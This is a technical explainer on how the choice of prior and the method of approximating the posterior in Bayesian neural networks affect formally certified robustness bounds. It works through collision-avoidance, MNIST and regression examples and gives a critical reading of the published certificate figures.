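# How prior choice in Bayesian neural networks shapes the safety certificates they yield

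## Bayesian neural networks and what a safety certificate says about them

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Ordinary training picks one set of weights, even though many others would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian network keeps the alternatives, each with a probability, and the spread of their predictions on a new input gives some measure of how much uncertainty the data leave about the output. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach as particularly appealing for safety-critical systems for this reason.

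A safety certificate for a Bayesian neural network is a proved bound on a stated safety quantity. A typical bound is that at least 98% of the probability over weights belongs to networks that give a safe output for every input in some range. The proof takes the distribution over weights as given, but that distribution depends on both the data and the prior, which is chosen before seeing any data. A different prior would generally lead to a different distribution and a different certified number, with an equally valid proof. How much assurance a certified 98% provides therefore depends on choices made outside the proof, such as the prior.

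### From prior to prediction

Write $w$ for the vector of all weights, $f^w(x)$ for the output of the network with weights $w$ on input $x$, and $\mathcal D$ for the training data, a list of inputs $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights that the modeller assumes before seeing the data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid w)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$ is the probability of the observed labels if $w$ were the right weights. For classification it usually comes from the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into class probabilities. For regression it is usually a Gaussian centred on the output. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

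$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)},\qquad p(\mathcal D)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, one averages the predictions of all networks, weighted by the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw .$$

The final decision is normally the class with the highest averaged probability or, in regression, the averaged output.

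The usual prior is an independent Gaussian on each weight with mean zero and a common variance $\gamma^2$. Most practitioners have used it in the form of weight decay. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the weight decay penalty $\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of this prior. Training with weight decay finds the single most probable set of weights under the posterior and discards the rest of the distribution. A small $\gamma^2$ holds the weights close to zero, and a large one gives the data more influence. The variance $\gamma^2$ is hard to choose on principle because nobody has prior beliefs about the size of individual weights.

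The exact posterior of a neural network cannot be computed in practice because the denominator $p(\mathcal D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. The numerator is easy to compute for any one $w$, which is enough to tell which of two networks is more probable. But a certificate concerns the share of posterior probability in a region of weight space, and computing that share requires the denominator. A small collision-avoidance network has about 5,000 weights, so a grid with only ten values per weight would need $10^{5000}$ evaluations. The integral has no closed form because the network's output depends nonlinearly on the weights. The posterior also has many separate peaks, and in modern networks it has millions of dimensions.

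### Four ways to approximate the posterior

Practical work therefore replaces the posterior with an approximate posterior $q(w)$, which is either a tractable distribution or a finite set of samples.

Mean-field variational inference fits a distribution in which all weights are independent, usually Gaussian, to the posterior. In the standard version, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, each weight has a mean and a standard deviation, and gradient descent adjusts both to minimise

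$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big]-\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The first term penalises distance from the prior and the second rewards fit to the data; correlations between weights are lost.

The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the weights of a trained network. The more sharply the training loss curves at that point, the narrower the Gaussian. Daxberger and colleagues note that one can apply the approximation even to a downloaded pretrained network, though it describes the posterior only around one peak.

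Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that keeping dropout on at prediction time and averaging several passes can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. The network does not change, so the uncertainty estimate takes little extra work.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of $w$ by simulating a particle that slides over a surface shaped by the posterior density. Neal was the first to use it in statistics, on neural networks, and he explains the method in his review *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012). HMC assumes no particular shape for the posterior and converges to the exact one if run long enough, but this takes a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021)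 ran it on 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still describes HMC-family sampling methods as more faithful to the posterior than variational inference, but computationally intensive and sensitive to their settings.

Many practitioners also alter the posterior on purpose. The temperature is the number $T$ in $p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto[p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)]^{1/T}$, where $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior and $T<1$ a narrower "cold" one which, as Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) put it in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, overcounts the data. In a tempered posterior the exponent applies to the likelihood alone. (Papers on verification unfortunately use the same letter $T$ for a set of inputs. In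 $P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)$ it always means the set.)

### Input sets and safe outputs in a collision-avoidance network

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a network give a wrong output. In an image, the change can be too small to see. In an aircraft, it might be a slight shift in the measured position of another plane, which ordinary sensor error could also produce. A certificate covers both deliberate changes and sensor error because it holds for every input in a given set.

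Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) worked through such a case in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their networks take four numbers that describe the geometry of an encounter with one oncoming aircraft, and score five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Take an encounter for which the correct advisory is strong left. The input set $T$ is a small box of similar geometries around this encounter. The safe output set $S$ contains every output in which strong left scores highest. This gives four linear inequalities, one for each rival advisory. A network with fixed weights $w$ is safe for this box if and only if $f^w(x)\in S$ for all $x\in T$.

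A Bayesian network has no fixed weights, so one can ask about safety in two ways. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole box:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\mathrm{Prob}_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\big(\forall x\in T:\ f^w(x)\in S\big).$$

Decision robustness, $D_{\text{safe}}$, instead concerns whether the averaged prediction stays in $S$ for every $x\in T$. Neither $P_{\text{safe}}$ nor $D_{\text{safe}}$ can be computed exactly for a general network, so Wicker and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on both. For $P_{\text{safe}}$, they find regions of weight space that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe and add up their posterior mass.

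Wicker and colleagues divided the whole space of encounters into 1.8 million boxes. They counted a box as safe if $P_{\text{safe}}$ provably exceeded 0.98 and as unsafe if it provably fell below 0.05. About 74% of the boxes were safe, 21% unsafe and 6% undecided. The system's accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. Strong turns had the lowest share of safe boxes, at 53% for strong left and 55% for strong right, against 78 to 80% for the other three advisories. Wicker and colleagues conjecture that the training set has fewer examples of strong turns. If so, the prior deserves the most scrutiny for these manoeuvres, since it has the most influence where data are scarce.

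### Three readings of 98%

Suppose the verifier, the program that computes the bound, returns 0.98 as the lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for the strong-left box. It is easy to slide between three statements:

- *Mass.* At least 98% of the posterior mass lies on networks that are safe throughout the box.
- *Frequency.* The deployed system gives a safe advisory on at least 98% of occasions.
- *Confidence.* We may be at least 98% confident that the system is safe.

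Only the statement about probability mass is proved, and the proof concerns the distribution given to the verifier. The 98% is not a confidence level for the proof. The bounds of Wicker and colleagues hold with certainty, whereas the earlier *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) estimated the same kind of probability by sampling, so its bounds could fail with some small chance $\delta$.

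Whether posterior mass can be converted into a frequency of safe outputs depends on how the aircraft uses the posterior. If it draws a fresh network for every decision, the step is sound within the box. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) shows that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is never higher than the probability of a safe output at any single input in $T$. It can be far lower. Suppose fifty equally probable networks each fail at one point of the box, a different point for each. Every network is unsafe somewhere, so $P_{\text{safe}}=0$, yet at any given point at least 49 of the 50 are safe.

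Most systems instead average the networks' predictions, so the same input always produces the same advisory. A high $P_{\text{safe}}$ does not guarantee that this advisory is correct. Suppose networks with 98% of the mass give strong left a probability of 0.21 and weak left 0.20, and split the rest evenly over the other three advisories. These networks are all safe, though narrowly. If the remaining 2% give weak left a probability of 1, the average for strong left is $0.98\times0.21\approx0.206$, and the average for weak left is $0.98\times0.20+0.02=0.216$. The system therefore wrongly advises weak left every time, even though $P_{\text{safe}}=0.98$.

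A stricter safe set fixes this. If an output cannot be negative and safety means that it exceeds a positive number $a$, then its average is at least $a\,P_{\text{safe}}$ everywhere in $T$. For example, if safety means a probability above 0.52 for strong left and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.98, the average probability of strong left is at least $0.98\times0.52\approx0.51$, more than all the other advisories together. The alternative is to bound the average directly, which is the purpose of $D_{\text{safe}}$.

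The frequency statement also requires a distribution over encounters, and Wicker and colleagues stated in 2020 that they assume none. The 74% in the later study is a share of boxes, and encounters may well fall in some boxes a thousand times more often than in others. If encounters were spread evenly over the boxes, and the system drew a new network each time, the guaranteed rate of correct advisories would be about $0.74\times0.98$, or 73%. The boxes do not cover encounters with two intruders at once.

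The confidence statement holds however poor the prior was in one case, when the operator draws a single network from the approximate posterior and installs it. Before the draw, the chance that this network will be safe on the box is at least 98%, because the randomness lies in the draw itself. This requires that the correct advisory is already known, so that each network is definitely either safe or unsafe.

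Wicker and colleagues suggested in 2020 that $P_{\text{safe}}$ could also be used when a network represents an uncertain environment, such as the unknown dynamics of a machine under control. The 98% then has to be a degree of belief about the world. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) gives the textbook conditions under which the posterior at $T=1$ is the right update: the prior and the likelihood are well specified, and inference is exact. If the prior puts almost all its mass on smooth functions and the real dynamics have a cliff between two data points, nearly every network in the posterior can be safe just because the prior gave such cliffs almost no probability. If inference is inexact and $q$ misstates the posterior probability of the safe set by up to $\varepsilon$, the exact posterior probability could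 be as low as $0.98-\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is usually unknown for networks of practical size.

### The chain from prior to decision

A certified number is the product of several steps:

$$p(w),\,p(\mathcal D\mid w)\;\to\;p(w\mid\mathcal D)\;\to\;p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\;\to\;q(w)\;\to\;\text{bound}\;\to\;\text{decision}.$$

The modeller's prior and likelihood, together with the data, determine the exact posterior, which nobody computes. A change of temperature may replace it with another distribution. The approximation method then produces $q$, and the verifier bounds the safe mass of $q$. The notation tends to obscure the substitution of $q$ for the posterior. For example, Wicker and colleagues state in the 2023 paper that they write $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$ for whichever approximation they use.

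A loose lower bound makes the certificate conservative, since the true safe mass of $q$ can only be higher than the certified figure. But a poor prior, a change of temperature or a crude approximation can raise the figure as easily as lower it, and the verifier cannot detect either effect.

It is also easy to change two steps at once. In the collision-avoidance study, the prior variance was 2.5 for the networks trained with HMC and 0.5 for those trained with variational inference. The HMC networks had a higher average lower bound on decision robustness, and Wicker and colleagues took this as support for earlier findings that HMC gives more robust networks. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the prior.

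The last step is to compare the bound with a threshold and make a decision. Wicker and colleagues say their thresholds reflect "a strong belief that a value is safe or unsafe", and that regulators could use a table of certified boxes to judge whether a system is fit for deployment. A regulator who uses the table that way is treating probability mass as confidence that the system is safe, or as how often it will be safe, and needs the corresponding assumptions about the prior, the posterior approximation and the encounters that aircraft meet.

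## How a certified bound is computed from a posterior

The verifier computes a certificate from an input set $T$, a safe output set $S$, the network architecture and the approximate posterior $q$. The prior, the likelihood and the training data affect the result only through $q$.

### Safety as a region of weight space

For a given $T$ and $S$, every weight vector is either safe or unsafe. Let $H$ be the set of all safe ones:

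$$H=\{w:\ f^w(x)\in S\ \text{for all}\ x\in T\}.$$

A network drawn from $q$ is safe on the whole of $T$ exactly when its weights lie in $H$. Writing $q(R)$ for the probability that $q$ gives to a region $R$ of weight space, we get

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\int_H q(w)\,dw=q(H).$$

Probabilistic robustness, $P_{\text{safe}}$, is the mass that the posterior $q$ assigns to the set $H$ of safe weights. This set has a complicated shape, and even deciding whether a single weight vector belongs to it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But a lower bound requires only part of $H$. If $\hat H$ is a set of provably safe weights, then $q(\hat H)\le P_{\text{safe}}$. Likewise, if $\hat K$ is a set of provably unsafe weights, then $P_{\text{safe}}\le 1-q(\hat K)$.

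Decision robustness calls for bounds on the averaged prediction instead. Let $\bar p_c(x)=\mathbb E_{w\sim q}[\sigma_c(f^w(x))]$ be the averaged probability of class $c$, where $\sigma_c$ is the softmax output for that class. The verifier looks for numbers with

$$D^L_{\text{safe},c}\ \le\ \bar p_c(x)\ \le\ D^U_{\text{safe},c}\qquad\text{for all }x\in T.$$

If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, no input in $T$ can change the decision.

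### The weight-box algorithm

Wicker and colleagues introduced the basic algorithm in 2020 for lower bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$. It builds $\hat H$ out of boxes, because the mass of a box is easy to compute and a box is easy to push through a network:

1. Draw a weight vector $w_i$ from $q$.
2. Build a box $R_i$ around it by letting each weight vary by $\gamma$ standard deviations in either direction. The number $\gamma$ is the weight margin.
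3. Propagate the input box $T$ and the weight box $R_i$ through the network together. The result is an output box that provably contains $f^w(x)$ for every $x\in T$ and every $w\in R_i$.
4. If the output box lies inside $S$, every network in $R_i$ is safe, so keep $R_i$. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat $N$ times and add up the mass of the boxes kept.

When $q$ is a Gaussian with independent weights, the mass of a box with sides $[l_j,u_j]$ has a closed form:

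$$q(R)=\prod_{j}\frac12\left[\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt2\,s_j}\right)-\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt2\,s_j}\right)\right],$$

where $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of weight $j$, and erf is the error function, a standard integral of the bell curve. Each factor is the chance that one weight falls between its two limits. The masses can only be added if the boxes do not overlap, since otherwise some weights would count twice.

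The choice of $\gamma$ is a compromise because a wider weight box holds more mass but also produces a wider output box, which is less likely to fit inside $S$.

For the upper bound, which Wicker and colleagues added in 2023, the algorithm must find weight boxes in which every network is unsafe. A single bad input makes a network unsafe, so the algorithm runs an adversarial attack on the sampled network to find a promising input $x$, then propagates the weight box with $x$ held fixed. If the whole output box lies outside $S$, every network in the weight box fails at $x$.

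### One propagation step with numbers

Interval bound propagation, the simpler way to carry out step 3, replaces every number in the network with a range. Take a network that consists of one neuron with two inputs, $z_1\in[1,2]$ and $z_2\in[-1,1]$. Suppose the draw happened to land on the posterior means and that the weight margin is 2.5 standard deviations, which gives:

- $W_1\in[0.5,0.7]$, with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.04
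- $W_2\in[-0.4,-0.2]$, with mean $-0.3$ and standard deviation 0.04
- bias $b\in[0,0.1]$, with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.02

The smallest and largest values of a product of two ranges always occur at corners. For $W_1z_1$ the four corners are 0.5, 1.0, 0.7 and 1.4, so the range is $[0.5,1.4]$. For $W_2z_2$ they are 0.4, $-0.4$, 0.2 and $-0.2$, so the range is $[-0.4,0.4]$. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends, with the bias, gives

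$$[0.5-0.4+0,\ \ 1.4+0.4+0.1]=[0.1,\ 1.9].$$

With the common ReLU activation function, $\max(0,\cdot)$, the range stays the same because it is already positive. If the safe set is $S=[0.05,2]$, the range lies inside it, so every parameter setting in the weight box is safe. Each of the three parameters has a 98.76% chance of lying within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean, so the box holds $0.9876^3\approx0.963$ of the posterior mass. This box alone proves that $P_{\text{safe}}\ge0.963$.

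With the weights fixed at their means, the same calculation gives $[0.35,1.55]$. The weight box therefore widens the output range by half, from 1.2 to 1.8. In a deeper network, this output range becomes an input range for the next layer, and the widening compounds. The calculation also bounds each neuron separately, even though neurons in a layer share the same inputs, so the final output box usually includes combinations of values that no actual network and input could produce.

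Linear bound propagation reduces this loss by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs and weights instead of two constants. The products are the difficulty, since weight and activation both vary. Because $W-W^L$ and $z-z^L$ are never negative when $W^L$ and $z^L$ are the lower limits, their product is not negative either, and rearranging it gives

$$Wz\ \ge\ W^Lz+Wz^L-W^Lz^L.$$

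In the example, linear propagation shows that $W_1z_1$ is at least 1.0 whenever $z_1=2$, whereas the interval method retains only the overall minimum of 0.5. Its computation time grows with the square of the number of layers, while that of the interval method grows in proportion to the number of layers. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues applied both methods to a vertical collision avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons, and linear propagation took about five times as long. It raised the bound from 0.970 to 0.987 for a property requiring the network to advise a steep climb throughout a set of encounters, but only from 0.974 to 0.980 for the corresponding descent property.

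### Bounding the averaged prediction

For decision robustness there is no test in step 4. Every box counts, safe or not, because every network contributes to the average. For non-overlapping boxes $J_1,\dots,J_n$, Wicker and colleagues proved that

$$D^L_{\text{safe},c}=\sum_{i}q(J_i)\min_{x\in T,\,w\in J_i}\sigma_c(f^w(x))\;+\;\sigma^L\Big(1-\sum_i q(J_i)\Big)$$

is a valid lower bound, where $\sigma^L$ is the lowest value the output can take. The sum assumes that each box performs as badly as it possibly could. The last term covers the mass that no box has reached and assigns it the worst conceivable output, which is 0 for a softmax probability. The upper bound has the same form with maxima, and the uncovered mass gets the value 1.

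Suppose two boxes hold 60% and 30% of the posterior mass, and the probability of the correct class is at least 0.9 throughout the first and at least 0.7 throughout the second. Then $D^L_{\text{safe}}=0.6\times0.9+0.3\times0.7+0.1\times0=0.75$. Since this is above one half, the decision is certainly correct throughout $T$. In practice the minimum probabilities are not known exactly either, so the verifier uses a lower value, computed from the lowest raw output for the correct class and the highest raw outputs for all the others.

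The formula implies that a lower bound on a class probability can never exceed the mass the boxes cover, and that the gap between the upper and lower bounds is at least the uncovered mass. In regression, an unbounded output has no finite worst value, so the formula, taken literally, gives no bound unless the boxes cover the whole posterior. Finite boxes cannot do this for a Gaussian.

### When the posterior is a finite set of samples

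Hamiltonian Monte Carlo returns a list of $N$ weight vectors instead of a Gaussian. The certification algorithm then sets the weight margin to zero, so each weight box shrinks to a single point with that sample's probability, normally $1/N$. The verifier propagates only the input box through one ordinary network at a time, and the lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of samples that pass.

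A bound is easier to compute from a sampled posterior than from a variational one. The sampled points do not overlap, they leave no mass uncovered, and the output ranges are narrower because each point fixes the weights. In the collision-avoidance study, computing a bound took 0.073 seconds on average for the sampled posterior and 0.544 seconds for the variational one.

The certificate covers only the sampled networks. With 50 equally weighted samples, $P_{\text{safe}}>0.98$ means that all 50 networks passed, but it proves nothing about a 51st network from the same sampler. This does not matter if the aircraft carries those 50 networks and averages their outputs for every decision, because the certificate then covers exactly the deployed system. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, prove such a certificate for the average over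 a known, fixed set of samples. They add that if the set changes at every prediction, statistical confidence intervals are needed instead.

### The statistical alternative

Statistical intervals were in fact the earlier approach. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli and colleagues treated each draw from $q$ as a coin toss. They drew a network, ran a verifier for ordinary networks on it, recorded whether it passed, and used the share of passes as an estimate $\hat p$ of the true probability $p$. They asked for an error of at most $\theta$, except with a probability of at most $\delta$. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for averages of independent trials, gives a sufficient number of draws:

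$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $\theta=\delta=0.075$, the values used in all their experiments, this comes to a maximum of 292 draws. The method may use fewer because it checks after every draw whether it can stop. A sharper inequality needs fewer draws when the probability is near 0 or 1. For example, it needs at most 181 if a preliminary confidence interval lies entirely above 0.9.

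The number of draws does not depend on how many weights the network has, which is a large advantage over boxes. The drawback is that the estimate is imprecise. An estimate of 0.98 with these settings supports only the claim that $p$ is at least 0.905, and the procedure can fail up to 7.5% of the time. By the Chernoff bound, setting both parameters to 0.01 would require about 26,500 draws, each with its own verification problem.

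The guarantee is also only as good as the check on each network. Cardelli and colleagues used a formal verifier for handwritten digits, but it scaled so poorly that they let only one small feature of each image vary. For whole images and traffic signs they ran known attacks instead, so passing meant only that those attacks had failed.

Wicker and colleagues contrast their bounds with these by stating that theirs hold "with probability 1", where the probability is over the algorithm's random draws. The weight-box algorithm also draws at random, but an unlucky draw only produces a box that fails the test or holds little mass, which lowers the bound without making it false. The bound still applies only to mass under $q$, however far $q$ is from the exact posterior.

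### What the 2023 experiments certified

The collision-avoidance study used 40 Bayesian networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 neurons. To bound $P_{\text{safe}}$, the verifier used linear propagation with five weight boxes and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. It classified 74.0% of regions as safe and 20.6% as unsafe. (Wicker and colleagues' counts of safe, unsafe and undecided regions add up to 10,987 more than their stated total, with nearly all of the excess in the row for strong left turns. Correcting for this changes the percentages by at most half a point.) Computing the 3.6 million bounds took 61 hours on a parallel system.

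They also certified networks for two industrial regression tasks, and asked how large an input perturbation the networks could tolerate while more than 70% of the posterior mass remained provably safe. For predicting the strength of concrete, the typical certified radius was about 0.03, and at about 0.06 the verifier could typically prove that the safe mass was below 70%, so the true limit lies between the two. For predicting the output of a power plant, the figures were roughly 0.18 and 0.32.

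MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is harder because each image has 784 pixels. The network had 128 hidden neurons, and the verifier used interval propagation with five boxes. Over 1,000 test images, the average lower bound on the probability of the correct digit stayed above 0.5 when every pixel could change by up to 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wicker and colleagues also certified uncertainty by checking whether an attacker could force a confident answer on pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct. They defined a confident answer as a probability above 0.4 for any digit. On average, the verifier ruled this out for changes of up to 0.06 per pixel but could guarantee nothing at 0.10.

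The traffic-sign experiment used a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters to tell a 50 km/h speed limit from a construction warning in colour photographs. With ordinary training, the network reached 98% accuracy, but the verifier could not certify any images. With a form of robust training, accuracy fell to about 72%, and the verifier certified 53.8% of 250 test images as correct for every change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. Wicker and colleagues say this accuracy is too low for deployment.

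The accurate network's bound of zero does not show that it was unsafe. A bound can fail because an attack exists or because the output boxes were too wide, and the verifier's result does not distinguish the two cases. But an operator who needed a certificate would still have had to choose a system that misreads more than one sign in four.

### Robust training changes the likelihood

The MNIST and traffic-sign networks both used a training method from the 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues. The standard likelihood of a label $y$ is the softmax probability $\sigma_y(f^w(x))$ at the training input. The robust likelihood mixes it with the lowest probability that the label receives anywhere within a distance $\eta$ of that input:

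$$p(y\mid x,w)=\lambda\,\sigma_y(f^w(x))+(1-\lambda)\min_{|x'-x|\le\eta}\sigma_y(f^w(x')).$$

They used $\lambda=0.25$, so the worst case had three times the weight of the actual input. For example, if a network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.95 on the original image and 0.30 on the worst nearby image, its robust likelihood is $0.25\times0.95+0.75\times0.30\approx0.46$. A network with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.75 has a robust likelihood of about 0.78, so it gets more posterior probability even though it fits the original image less well.

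The minimum is too hard to compute exactly, so training uses the lower bound from interval propagation. This bound is differentiable, so variational inference and HMC can both use it with small changes. Training on it also favours networks for which interval propagation gives tight bounds, which later helps the verifier.

Wicker and colleagues tested this with five inference methods on MNIST, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Under the standard likelihood, certified accuracy was zero for all five. They also trained networks on the worst inputs an attack could find. These networks resisted the attack on around 80% of images, but their certified accuracy was still zero. With interval bounds in the likelihood, the best method reached a certified accuracy of 75% on MNIST, and about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for changes of up to 1/255. To check that the gain did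 not come merely from training and testing with the same kind of bound, they also measured it with linear propagation.

The resulting certificate applies to a different posterior. In the ordinary model, the likelihood describes how labels arise. The robust model adds a requirement that the network behave well at inputs near the data, where nobody has observed a label. This may be sensible, since a slightly altered speed-limit sign is still a speed-limit sign. But the requirement acts much like a prior favouring stable functions, so part of the certified robustness comes from this assumption rather than from the data.

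### How much mass a weight box can hold

The worked example had three parameters, and one box held 96% of the mass. Real networks have thousands or more, and the mass of a box is a product with one factor for each of them. A factor of 0.9876 is harmless three times over. Over 1,000 independent Gaussian weights it gives $0.9876^{1000}\approx4\times10^{-6}$, or about four in a million. The following figures are for a single box centred on the posterior mean, which is the best possible position:

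| Margin in standard deviations | Mass for 1 weight | Mass for 1,000 weights | Mass for 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.4% | $6\times10^{-21}$ | practically zero |
| 2.5 | 98.8% | $4\times10^{-6}$ | practically zero |
| 3 | 99.7% | 6.7% | practically zero |
| 3.5 | 99.95% | 63% | $6\times10^{-21}$ |
| 4 | 99.994% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 4.3 | 99.998% | 98% | 18% |
| 5 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 94% |

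A box centred on the posterior mean needs a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations to hold 98% of the mass with 1,000 weights, and about 5.2 with 100,000. The algorithm centres its boxes on random draws instead, so they hold much less mass. With 1,000 weights and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, the average mass of such a box is around $10^{-35}$.

Adding boxes increases the covered posterior mass only in proportion to their number. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the number of boxes has to grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. For boxes of a fixed margin, this estimate looks far too low, because the mass of each box shrinks exponentially with the number of weights. Even if every box could hold four millionths of the posterior mass, reaching 98% would take more than 260,000 boxes.

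These numbers are hard to reconcile with the published runs, which used 3 to 10 boxes with margins of 2 to 3 standard deviations. The network for concrete has eight inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, which makes 1,001 parameters. Ten boxes with a margin of 2 can hold at most $6\times10^{-20}$ of the posterior mass, while the reported certificates require more than 0.7. The collision-avoidance networks have four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs, which makes 1,255 parameters. Five boxes with a margin of 2.5 can hold less than one part in a million of the mass, yet 74% of the regions have a reported $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98. Wicker and colleagues give a figure of about 5,000 parameters for these networks, which would make the limit even lower. The certificates of unsafety have the same problem, since they require unsafe boxes with more than 95% of the mass. The bounds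 on decision robustness do too, because the average gap between upper and lower bound was 0.08 for the variational networks, which implies that the boxes covered at least 92% of the mass.

The appendices of the 2023 paper do not explain the difference. They contain a correction for overlapping boxes, based on the Bonferroni inequalities, but the combined mass of such boxes can never exceed the sum of their separate masses. The exact definition of the margin does not explain it either, because the pseudocode multiplies $\gamma$ by the variance of each weight instead of the standard deviation, which would make the boxes narrower for any standard deviation below 1.

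One possible clue is that, in the 2020 version of the algorithm, Wicker and colleagues write that they merge overlapping safe boxes "iteratively over each dimension", and their pseudocode has no step that checks the merged boxes again. If merging means replacing two boxes with the smallest box that contains both, it can add a lot of unverified mass. For example, a square from 0 to 1 on both axes and another from 0.5 to 1.5 together cover an area of 1.75, but the smallest square containing both has an area of 2.25 and includes corners that belong to neither. With thousands of dimensions, such corners could make up nearly all of the merged box. This is a conjecture about the implementation, and neither paper confirms it.

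The theorem is sound, so safe boxes that do not overlap give a valid lower bound. It is still unclear, however, whether the procedure as described produced the percentages reported for Gaussian posteriors. Until someone reproduces them, it would be unwise to base a safety case on the 74% figure. Certificates for finite samples do not have this problem, because the sampled points carry all the probability mass by definition.

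### Later verifiers

One way to tighten the bound is to search for better weight boxes. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the earlier approach of sampling regions of weight space as loose and prone to underestimate robustness. Their two algorithms expand weight boxes step by step and use the network's gradient to guide the search for safe weights. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds were up to 40% tighter than the best earlier ones. On the MNIST networks, the expansion took 8 iterations to give a meaningful bound and at most 13 to reach its highest value. This fits the table above, in which the mass is negligible over a long range of margins and then rises steeply. Starting with wider steps would have required a manual search for the right step size and could have lowered the final bound.

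Boxes of weights are also used outside Bayesian networks. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) applies interval propagation to a box containing every weight vector that training could have produced if up to $k$ training examples had been different. The resulting output range limits how much the loss on a given test input could have changed. This method uses no posterior, so the box does not need to contain any particular share of probability.

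For Bayesian networks, a more radical solution is to stop dividing up weight space. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, argue that the weight-box method works only for small networks or small posterior variances. A small variance helps because a box can then extend over many standard deviations while the weights themselves hardly change, so that the output box still fits inside the safe set. Their own method bounds the averaged prediction by working backwards through the layers. Let $z$ be the activations that enter a layer, $W_k$ the random weights and biases of that layer, $\phi_k$ the activation function, and $h$ the softmax function (or, in regression, no function at all). They define

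$$V_K(z)=\mathbb E\big[h(W_K(z,1))\big],\qquad V_{k-1}(z)=\mathbb E\big[V_k(\phi_k(W_{k-1}(z,1)))\big].$$

Here $V_k(z)$ is the average final prediction, given that the activations at layer $k$ are $z$. The last function in the recursion, $V_0(x)$, is the averaged prediction for the input $x$. After the first step, these functions have no simple form, so the method bounds each one between two piecewise linear functions and passes those bounds back to the previous layer.

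The advantage comes from averaging over the weights in each layer instead of assuming the worst combination. For given activations, the input to a neuron is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is also Gaussian, and the average of its ReLU has an exact formula. In the one-neuron example, the average output over the whole posterior lies between about 0.35 and 1.55 for all inputs in the set. This is almost the same range as for weights fixed at their means, and much narrower than the $[0.1,1.9]$ from the weight box, which left out the remaining 4% of the posterior mass.

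Adams and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that cuts off each weight's distribution at a few standard deviations. They note that with two hidden layers of 48 neurons and a cut at three standard deviations, the earlier method verifies only 0.1% of the posterior. That figure comes from the same arithmetic as in the table, applied to about 2,500 weights. On regression tasks, their own bounds covered the entire distribution and were still one to four orders of magnitude tighter. For a robot-arm dataset and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.07, compared with 10.8 for the earlier method with a cut at three standard deviations. On MNIST with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, their method certified changes of up to 0.0150 per pixel, compared with 0.0102 for the earlier one. The earlier method certified slightly larger changes only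 for convolutional networks, and its figures there are not guarantees for the full posterior.

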